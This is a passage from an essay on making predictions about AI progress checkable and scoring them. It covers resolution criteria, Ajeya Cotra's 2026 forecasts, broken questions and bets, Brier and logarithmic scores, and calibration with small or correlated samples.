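She first has to choose an event. She means jobs that a company needs done and AI finishes without help, so benchmark exercises don't count. OpenAI publishes a figure close to this, based on estimates of how long its research tasks would take a person and how often its AI agents complete them by themselves. The tasks include launching training runs and writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October.

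She then decides that AI "does" the work once it completes 80% of these tasks. To see how demanding that is, she extends the trend to October 2027. If the success rate keeps gaining the same number of percentage points a month, it reaches 73%. But a success rate can't pass 100%, so she also extends the trend in odds, which grew 3.6-fold between March and October, from about 0.15 to 0.54. Another year at that pace takes the rate to 83%. Her 80% threshold is between these two estimates, so she will learn something from either outcome.

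She replaces "soon" with two dates. The figure must be for October 2027, and OpenAI must publish it by the end of that year. Without the second date, she could wait indefinitely for a late report. She also names a colleague to judge the forecast if OpenAI stops publishing the figure. The colleague will use the nearest comparable figures, or cancel the forecast if there are none.

Her record now reads: "In October 2027, OpenAI's agents will complete at least 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, according to figures OpenAI publishes by 31 December 2027: 45%." Underneath, she writes that the trend points to about 80%, but the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models, so the remaining failures may be the hardest to fix. She adds that researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

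Finally, she writes down what would change her mind. If the odds keep growing at the same pace, the success rate for March 2027 will be about 57%. She will raise her forecast to 65% if the rate is higher and cut it to 25% if it is lower. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so her possible later forecasts average 45%, as they should.

Making somebody else's prediction checkable is harder. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this claim checkable. It lists three things such an AI could do: carry out AI research without people, do nearly all the remote work of most scientific laboratories, and do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.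 If AI plainly can't do any of them by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Anthropic gave no probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so the post assumes about 50%, though its author's own estimate was 6%.

July 2027 was a long way off, so the post also sets out milestones along the way, mostly by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027*. By March 2026, AI should usually succeed at tasks that take one of the company's engineers a day, and by September, at tasks that take many months. OpenAI's October figure of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours is far behind that schedule. But Anthropic could fairly reject the comparison, because it never agreed to the schedule and the figure comes from a different company. It couldn't fairly do so if it had published its own milestones.

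### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra set her own milestones and publicly revisited them in March and August. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 20% chance to a figure below 15 hours and another 20% to one too long for METR to measure precisely, which she thought would mean a true horizon of about 40 hours or more. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Her median was higher because the recent pace might be faster.

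Five weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that METR could hardly tell what the limit of its abilities was.

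Cotra was still right to react. With ten months to go, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow from 12 hours to 68, or from 5.3 hours to 30. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, 12 hours would become 32. The result would stay below her median of 24 hours only if the true horizon was near the bottom of the interval and progress also slowed to the old pace. She didn't rely on the 12-hour estimate anyway. Planned Obsolescence notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

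Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, but she had also changed what she was predicting. The January forecast was about what METR would report, while the March one was about what METR would find if it could make the measurement, which she doubted it could.

The source, METR, turned out to be the weak part of her record. She had said in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that she wasn't thinking too hard about how those might change the results. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks two weeks later, and in March it corrected a mistake in its calculations. From May, it warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, where her median lay. METR also skips some models, and by August it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

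An AI system's estimated time horizon also depends on the statistical method. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both count as tenfold gains on METR's scale. A forecast of "the time horizon" should therefore specify METR's published figure and the version of the test.

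Cotra's ten forecasts about particular tasks had looser tests. Where a trial would cost too much, she planned to rely on friends who understood AI well. She would let the AI spend about as much as a person would charge for the job. According to Planned Obsolescence, she scored the forecasts this way on 13 August.

| | Easier task (80% by December) | Harder task (20% by December) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
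| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry: not done |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell: probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named favourite: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

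She expected about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones to be done by the end of the year, so these results fit her probabilities well. She also concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The record can't support a figure like that, because each forecast has only one date. To measure the pace, she would have needed to write down when she expected each task to be done.

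Cotra decided that she had set the two video thresholds too close together. An AI that can make the longer film can presumably make the shorter one, so her 80% and 20% implied a 60% chance that AI would end the year able to make only the shorter one. But the hardest part may be making four coherent minutes. If so, AI will become able to make both films at nearly the same time, and she had in effect given two very different probabilities to the same forecast.

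Some of the wording changed between January and August. The January forecast compared AI with "a top player" of *Slay the Spire 2*, while the August version compared it with a top player with 50 hours' practice, who would be easier to match. This didn't affect the verdict, since AI agents had lost all 21 of their games at a slightly raised difficulty. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by December, which meant the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. By August she was asking when a company would rather lose those staff than its AI. She thinks both points will come at about the same time, but the January forecast can only be judged by the first. She also called a task "falsified" once AI had done it, even when she had expected it to, so a hasty reader could think her correct forecasts were wrong.

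By early December, with less than four weeks left, her 24-hour median was almost certainly too low, but how much too low depended on which tasks she accepted. In November, METR had published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It used much longer and more open-ended tasks than the ones she had forecast, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes.

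Her median for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. That median also looked low. OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July, and Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. That quarter's revenue is equivalent to $67 billion a year.

Even after the Riemann proof, it was unclear whether the prediction about a mathematics paper had come true. A mathematician had guided the work, so it wasn't "from scratch", and it first appeared as computer code. Zvi Mowshowitz still described AI as remarkably bad at writing in *AI #196*, which covered the same week's news. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the forecast. If she had predicted a result good enough for a top journal and allowed people to write it up,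 she could probably have settled the forecast in the summer.

After METR studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Cotra, who now works at METR, said that the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and gives METR's estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress. Doubling the rate of progress is still far short of automating AI research, which nobody had done.

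### Questions that broke

Other forecasts have lost the source that was meant to settle them. The 2025 survey asked about OpenAI's persuasion rating, which OpenAI later deleted. The organisers could have written a rule for this in advance, though every rule has a drawback. If deletion counts as "No", people have to forecast whether OpenAI will keep the category as well as how persuasive its models will become. If deletion cancels the question, a company might drop a category just as a model is about to earn a high rating, and the forecast would go unscored in the case that mattered. Naming a judge to settle the question can avoid both problems, if the forecasters trust the judge.

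Forecasting questions about benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because somebody has to run the test and publish the result. Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. That is 82% of the tasks it tried but 80% of the full set, so people could have disputed whether it reached a threshold of 81%. A careful question specifies who may report the score and how much of the benchmark they must run. The threshold should also be well below 100%, because near the top of the scale a few faulty test items can decide the result.

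Cotra's own entry in that survey shows why forecasters should write down their reasons. She predicted yearly revenue of about $17 billion for the three companies, and the answer was $30.5 billion. She noticed afterwards that she had taken the question to mean total revenue for 2025, when it was about December's revenue multiplied by 12. The 2025 total was roughly $17 billion, so the misreading seemed to explain her whole error. Then she realised that she must have reached her number by multiplying the organisers' starting figure of about $4.5 billion, so the misreading had made no difference. The starting figure was probably too low, but the same multiple of the likelier $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, still short of the answer. If she had noted her method in 2024, she wouldn't have had to reconstruct it.

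The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that was clear enough but didn't measure what the institute first reported. In 2025 it gave its expert panel descriptions of AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of it.

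The share of experts expected to vote for an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid. She should answer 20%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. Another expert might think that everyone will agree in 2030, with a 20% chance that they agree on "rapid". Her average forecast of the vote is also 20%. Readers on a forum pointed out that the institute had confused the two, and it corrected its report that December.

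The institute chose its odd wording because no outside source could settle whether several paragraphs about novels, robots and holiday bookings had come true, but it could score the answers against the panel's later votes. It could have kept the votes and asked for the probability that more than half the panel would choose "rapid", but a second flaw would have remained. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less than that in 2030 still had to choose "slow", so the answers couldn't distinguish people who expected steady progress from people who expected almost none.

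### Where to keep the record

A private note takes little effort and protects forecasters from misremembering what they predicted, which is most of what some people need. But it gives nobody else a reason to believe them, because a person could write ten contradictory notes and show only the one that came true.

Publishing the whole list in advance prevents that. It also lets strangers object to the scoring, as several did when Cotra announced that the mathematics forecast had failed. But the forecaster usually still does the scoring. Cotra used two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, for much of it. Their results differed on the birthday party, and Fable's first answer wrongly counted the four-minute video as something AI had already done. Outsiders can also keep score. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects news that bears on well-known predictions about AI and saves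 a copy of each source, so the evidence remains if a forecaster deletes a web page.

On a prediction platform such as Metaculus, other people can criticize the wording of a question before the answer is known, and someone other than the forecaster usually decides the result. The platform also records the date of every revision. This guards against vague wording and lenient judging, but only if the person who writes the question has no power over the outcome. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz opened markets on whether he would publish reports on two new AI models, partly to help himself decide. This was harmless, but he could determine the outcome of either market by choosing whether to publish.

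Bets make forecasters lose money if they are wrong, and give their opponents a reason to read the terms closely. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, bet $100 with a reader called Vitor that AI would learn to draw complicated scenes. They agreed on five descriptions, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. On 1 June 2025 the best image model would draw ten pictures of each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one picture was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

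Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using Google's Imagen. But Imagen wouldn't draw people at the time, so the pictures showed robots instead, and readers argued that other details were wrong too. A data-labelling company had its staff check the pictures, and they sided against him. He withdrew the claim and waited. In 2025 he announced again that he had won, this time with a newer model from OpenAI. The terms had a threshold, a date and a judge, but they didn't specify whether a robot could replace a farmer. He would have avoided the argument by waiting for the agreed date.

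Even a well-drafted bet shows little about what each side believes. Alexander could have accepted even odds whether he put his chance of winning at 55% or at 95%. Bets on distant events also tie up money. Timothy Lee made a bet about driverless cars with Ryan Avent in 2010 and won it in March 2026. A reader who offered Cotra a bet of up to $10,000 against early AGI raised this problem and suggested adjusting the terms for what each of them could earn by investing the money or would pay to borrow it.

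Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won, so Caplan paid him $100 at the start. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in 2030.

### What a precise question can miss

People who draft careful questions tend to choose events that are easy to define, and AI is unusually good at such tasks. Developers can train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Cotra wrote in August that she had chosen the tasks on her own list partly because they were easy to specify, so the fact that AI could do them early was weaker evidence about AI in general than it looked.

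One of her January forecasts was that the top score on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities, which combines dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169. Late in the year, Epoch AI gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including the two at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR got a similar result in November, when it had models design new AI evaluations and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

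Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that time horizons mislead people about real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. Four months at one company isn't much evidence about a trend, and agents at Anthropic may have done better. But Naam's argument shows how someone could forecast METR's figure perfectly and still be wrong about what AI is doing in offices.

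Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ran into the same problem with a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. People can argue about whether it came true, but Redwood Research's stronger objection is that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. When AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, staff reported that it sped them up by 20% to 40%. A study that AI Forecast Ledger later filed under the same prediction found that AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review everything.

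It is better to forecast several measures that could diverge than to go back to vague claims, which would only hide the problem. The AI Futures Project used to base its date for automated coding on time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would, so the group now also uses company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

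The researcher could do the same with her forecast about software. Next to the 45% for OpenAI's success rate, she could write: "By 31 December 2027, Epoch AI will report that a model meets its employee standard on its own work: 35%." This depends more on human judgement, and Epoch AI might never repeat the test, so she needs a fallback here too. But if OpenAI's agents pass 80% and Epoch AI's staff are still unimpressed, she could say that the success rate didn't measure what she meant by real work, and nobody could accuse her of inventing that objection afterwards.

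## How do you measure your own calibration?

To check her calibration, the researcher needs to compare the probabilities she gave with how often the events happened, across many resolved forecasts. Her forecast about OpenAI's success rate will resolve yes or no at the end of 2027, but an event with a 45% chance can easily go either way, so she won't be able to tell from that result alone whether 45% was the right probability.

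A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Suppose she has 20 resolved yes-or-no forecasts about what AI would achieve and sorts them by the probability she gave each one.

| Probability she gave | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
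| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

Her 20 probabilities add up to 10.6, the number of events she should have expected, and 11 happened. So she doesn't seem too hopeful or too sceptical about AI in general. But in every row, the share that came true is closer to 50% than the probability she gave, so she looks overconfident in both her "yes" and "no" forecasts.

Her groups are very small, but she can make them bigger by treating a 10% forecast as 90% confidence that the event won't happen. By that count, she was right in 9 of the 11 forecasts she made with 90% confidence (82%) and in 5 of the 9 she made with 70% confidence (56%). She should keep the full table too, because the combined figures wouldn't show whether she is generally too hopeful or too sceptical.

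### Why good calibration isn't enough

The researcher would have been perfectly calibrated if she had given all 20 events a 55% chance, since 11 of them happened, but her forecasts would not have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. A good forecaster also needs sharpness, which means giving probabilities far from the average rate or, when forecasting a quantity, giving narrow ranges. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, sum up the aim as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

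*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts Seattle's highest temperature on the Fourth of July from the records of past Julys. Over many years the forecasts would be well calibrated, but they would be the same whether or not a heatwave was on its way.

A forecaster who knows more can look less calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals choosing one of themselves as pope. Somebody who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. Her calibration looks worse, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did, but her forecasts were more useful for predicting the next pope.

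### Two ways to score a probability

A scoring rule turns each forecast into a penalty, and a good rule measures both calibration and sharpness. The two most common rules use the probability *p* that the forecaster gave the event and an outcome *y* that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

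The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Lower is better for both scores, though some websites reverse the sign. The better-informed forecaster of the papal election does better on both. Her average Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the person who gave everyone 1%, and her average logarithmic score is 0.032, against 0.056.

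The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 because he wanted a rule that forecasters couldn't beat by misreporting what they believed. To see why it works, suppose the researcher believes an event has a 70% chance, and is deciding what number *p* to write down. By her own lights she has a 70% chance of paying (1 − *p*)² and a 30% chance of paying *p*². Her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

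The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, which she can't change. The rest of the expected penalty is zero if she writes 70% and grows as she moves away from it in either direction. If she believes *q* and writes *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so writing what she believes always minimizes it.

With the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is −0.7 ln(*p*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). It is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), so *p* is again 0.7.

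A more obvious rule would penalize a forecaster by the distance between her probability and the outcome, but it would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't.

| What she writes when she believes 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
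| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Counting how often she was on the right side of 50% is no better. She would get the same credit for 51% as for 99%, so she would have no reason to think about which probability to give.

The researcher's 20 forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.206. Statisticians can split such a score into three parts, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Uncertainty is the 0.248 she would have scored by giving every event the average rate of 55%. Discrimination, her ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones, improves that score by 0.056. Miscalibration, the mismatch between her probabilities and the shares of events that came true, worsens it by 0.014. If she had used those shares as her probabilities, her score would have improved only to 0.192.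 She would gain more by getting better at telling which events will happen than by correcting her overconfidence.

### What a big surprise costs

The two scores differ most when something happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely, such as AI's olympiad gold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and subject experts gave it 8.6%.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Subject experts (8.6%) |
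|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The two groups had almost equally bad Brier scores, because the worst possible score is 1. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance scores 6.9 if it happens, and one who gives it no chance scores infinity, so a single careless forecast of zero can make a forecaster's average permanently infinite.

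The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures how strongly the result favours one over the other. The experts gave the event 3.7 times as high a probability as the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts by that ratio. The superforecasters' penalty was larger by 1.3, which is the natural logarithm of 3.7. Adding up logarithmic scores over many questions therefore adds up the evidence about whom to believe.

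Which of two forecasters does better can depend on the choice of score. Suppose 19 out of 20 events happen. One person gave all of them 99.9%, and another gave all of them 85%. The first person has the better Brier score (0.050 against 0.058, where lower is better), but the second has the better logarithmic score (0.25 against 0.35, where lower is also better). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements can persist no matter how many forecasts there are. Forecasters should choose the score before they know the results, for the same reason that they should choose the event beforehand.

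The logarithmic score is very sensitive to judging errors. Paleka and colleagues mention an automated method of resolving questions that gets 1% to 5% of them wrong. If there is a 2% chance that someone will wrongly mark an event as having happened, a forecaster who thinks the event has a 0.1% chance will score better, on average, by saying about 2%, which allows for the judge's possible error. The Brier score has the same problem, but judging errors affect it much less. For a private record, it is sensible to calculate both scores and look at the calibration table as well.

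### Whose score can you compare with yours?

You can compare scores directly only if they are for the same questions. Someone who forecasts events that almost never happen can get a Brier score below 0.05 without any skill by giving each one a 5% chance.

A blogger's results in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* show how much scores depend on the questions. In a 2023 contest, the blogger had a Brier score of 0.17 and came 31st out of 842. In a 2024 contest, the blogger had a worse score, 0.20, but came 17th out of 1,002. The scores alone suggest that the blogger got worse, but the second set of questions was probably harder.

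Mixing easy and hard questions can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.125 overall. One who can't tell which rare events will happen, but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses by scoring 0.15, gets a better overall score of about 0.10. Anyone whose main worry about AI is a rare disaster should therefore score rare events separately.

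Since March 2026, ForecastBench, the contest for AI forecasters, has reported its results on a "Brier Index" that runs from 0 to 100%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that always giving coin-flip odds scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The new scale is easier to read, but it doesn't change the rankings or the difficulty of the questions.

### Checking ranges

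Many AI forecasts are about quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, and forecasters usually give a range for these. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside her 80% ranges. If the researcher has given 20 such ranges, about 16 should contain the answer. If she meant each range to leave a 10% chance on either side, about two answers should fall below their ranges and two above. Eight answers above their ranges and none below would suggest that she is too sceptical about AI as well as too sure of herself.

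Nicholas Carlini collected a large set of forecast ranges about AI through *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), which asked readers roughly 30 questions about what AI would be like in 2027 and 2030. Half of the questions asked for the probability of an event. The other half asked for a low and a high number that the reader was 90% sure the answer would fall between. Respondents could sign up for an email every January from 2026 to 2030 reminding them of their forecasts.

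Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, drew the first results from the spread of readers' ranges alone, long before any answers were known. One question asked what share of the human participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers gave such narrow ranges, in such different places, that at most half of them could be right whatever the answer. If the readers had been well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges over the whole quiz would contain the answer.

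One question like this wouldn't prove that the group was overconfident, because even well-calibrated people can do badly on a single question if they make up for it on others. But Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions. If no more than half the ranges can be right on each question, no set of outcomes could bring the group near 90% accuracy. This method reveals overconfidence without waiting until 2027, and it did so both for people who expect AI to take everyone's job and for people who think it is a fad.

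It can't show which respondents were overconfident, though. Someone who gave wide ranges may turn out to be well calibrated. Some people may also have given narrow ranges because a wide one feels like a useless answer. Carlini notes that anyone could have entered 0 to 100% on the programming question. That range would have been certain to include the right answer, but only because it ruled nothing out.

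Gneiting and Raftery propose an "interval score" that deals with this by penalizing width as well as misses. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it (twenty times for a 90% range). If the researcher gives 60 to 80 as her 80% range for a benchmark score, her penalty is 20 if the score lands inside, but 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 if it is 83. A colleague who said 50 to 90 gets a penalty of 40 in both cases. The researcher's narrower range gives her a lower average penalty only if she misses rarely or by little.

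People who state a full timeline can use a similar method, the continuous ranked probability score. It treats the timeline as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts, such as "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2029", and adds up their Brier scores. Nobody can calculate the full score until AGI arrives.

### How little 20 forecasts prove

The researcher looks overconfident in her table, but bad luck could easily have produced that result. If her probabilities were exactly right, her expected Brier score would be 0.144, but she would still have about a 14% chance of scoring as badly as her 0.206 or worse, assuming the events were independent. If the one 10% event that came true had not happened, the top row of her table would have made her look slightly too cautious.

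Making all 20 forecasts at the same probability helps only a little, because 20 is still a small sample. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events an 80% chance and only 13 of them, or 65%, happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 13 or fewer happen about 9% of the time. Someone whose 80% forecasts really come true only 65% of the time would still see at least the expected 16 happen about 12% of the time.

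The usual measure of this kind of luck is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. For *n* separate forecasts at 80%, it is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/*n*, which is 9 percentage points for 20 forecasts. Cutting it to 5 points takes 64 forecasts, and cutting it to 2.5 points takes 256. Each row of the table needs this many, so a person who uses ten different probabilities needs ten times as many in total.

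A calibration plot can show how far a curve might stray by luck. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) recommends drawing a band around the line of perfect calibration, wide enough to contain 90% of the curves that calibrated forecasters would produce by chance. Only a curve that leaves the band is good evidence of a problem. The researcher can do a rough version of this check by hand. If a calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 80%, between 13 and 19 of the events will happen about 96% of the time, so her 13 would be just inside that range.

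Even large forecasting sites have had too few AI questions for a firm verdict on their calibration. Metaculus (2023) examined its record on AI when it had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, partly to answer a claim that its users' combined forecasts were close to chance. It treated those forecasts as the true probabilities and simulated the outcomes repeatedly. The forecasts got a Brier score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, even though the simulation assumed they were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus concluded that the evidence couldn't show whether the forecasts were well or badly calibrated. Metaculus had a reason to defend its record, but its arithmetic is sound.

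### When one advance settles many questions

The Metaculus simulation assumed that each question resolved independently, but AI questions often don't. For example, the superforecasters' four misses on AI in the 2022 tournament amounted to one large mistake about language models.

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The typical correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was almost as high for benchmarks in different fields (0.68) as for those in the same field (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one dominant dimension of general ability behind the scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that some of the correlation arises because models improve over time, so a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. The figures also compare models, whereas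 a forecaster needs to know how strongly the outcomes of her questions are correlated. That correlation is surely lower, but assuming it is zero would be unjustified.

Even a small correlation does a lot of damage. If every pair among *n* forecasts has a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is 20/4.8, or about four. The standard error for forecasts at 80% rises from 9 points to 20, and 13 successes out of 20 is then unremarkable. Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand of them are worth less than five independent ones.

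Besides the failed persuasion question, the survey of 421 forecasters for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in three areas. The median forecasts reported by Epoch AI were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But if the three had been independent, a calibrated group would have seen them all happen about 12% of the time, and the true chance was probably higher because better models push up all the ratings together. Three results from one company in one year are weak evidence about whether the forecasters were calibrated.

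Ranking forecasters on questions with correlated outcomes can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who has to answer many questions that depend on one election. Her best chance of coming first is to assume that one side will win and answer everything accordingly, even if she thinks the election is a toss-up. She will do terribly half the time, but otherwise she will beat everyone who was honest about the uncertainty. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

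A forecaster who assumes very fast AI progress in every answer will look skilled after a year like 2026 and unskilled after a slow one, while the reverse is true for a sceptic. Good scores over several periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each, are better evidence of skill. Forecasting different kinds of outcomes also helps, because robot sales, court rulings, electricity prices and olympiad medals are less likely to depend on a single advance than five mathematics benchmarks are.

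### A long record without probabilities

You can't tell from the State of AI Report's 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses whether its forecasters are well calibrated, because the predictions have no probabilities. The record is still much better than none, since the report never edits the original wording and gives a reason for every grade.

Three imaginary people could all have made these 69 predictions and had exactly the same 33 come true (counting partial hits as misses).

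| Probabilities they gave | Events they expected | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 48% to every prediction | 33 | 0.25 |
| 90% to every prediction | 62 | 0.43 |
| 90% to the 33 that came true and 10% to the other 36 | 33 | 0.01 |

All three people have a hit rate of 48%, but the first is calibrated with no idea which predictions will succeed, the second is wildly overconfident, and the third is superb. The State of AI Report argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because it deliberately picks unlikely events, such as a particular deal collapsing within a year. Many of them probably were unlikely. But if its authors privately gave their predictions a 25% chance on average, they should have expected only about 17 hits, and getting 33 would mean they were much too cautious. Readers can't tell whether they were, because the report gives its predictions without probabilities.

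The hit rate is 48% if the 13 partial hits count as misses, 57% if they get half credit and 59% if they are left out. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists every verdict and shows how much judgement the grading takes. In 2021 the authors predicted that a model would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted this as a hit, although the model they cited had about a fifth as many and scored 89.53%, below the 90.88% it had to match. Yet when they predicted at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning and found about four, they called it partial.

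The report also breaks its record down by topic. It grades its predictions up to 2024 at 75% for industry and 38% for geopolitics, with half credit for partial hits, and concludes that its forecasts are better for technology companies than for governments. That may be true, but the geopolitics score comes from only four predictions, with one hit, one partial hit and two misses. If one of those misses had been a hit, the score would have been 63%. The overall score fell from 60% for the 2024 predictions to 45% for the 2025 ones, but with only ten predictions a year, that drop could also be luck.

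Future editions could fix the main problem by printing a probability beside each new prediction. Readers can already do this themselves. The 2026 edition has nine open predictions, including one that a US state will make businesses accept claims from consumers' AI agents, and anyone can write down a probability for each and score it next autumn. One prediction reads only "AGI 2027," so readers will have to make up their own rules for scoring it.

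## Does keeping a record improve judgement?

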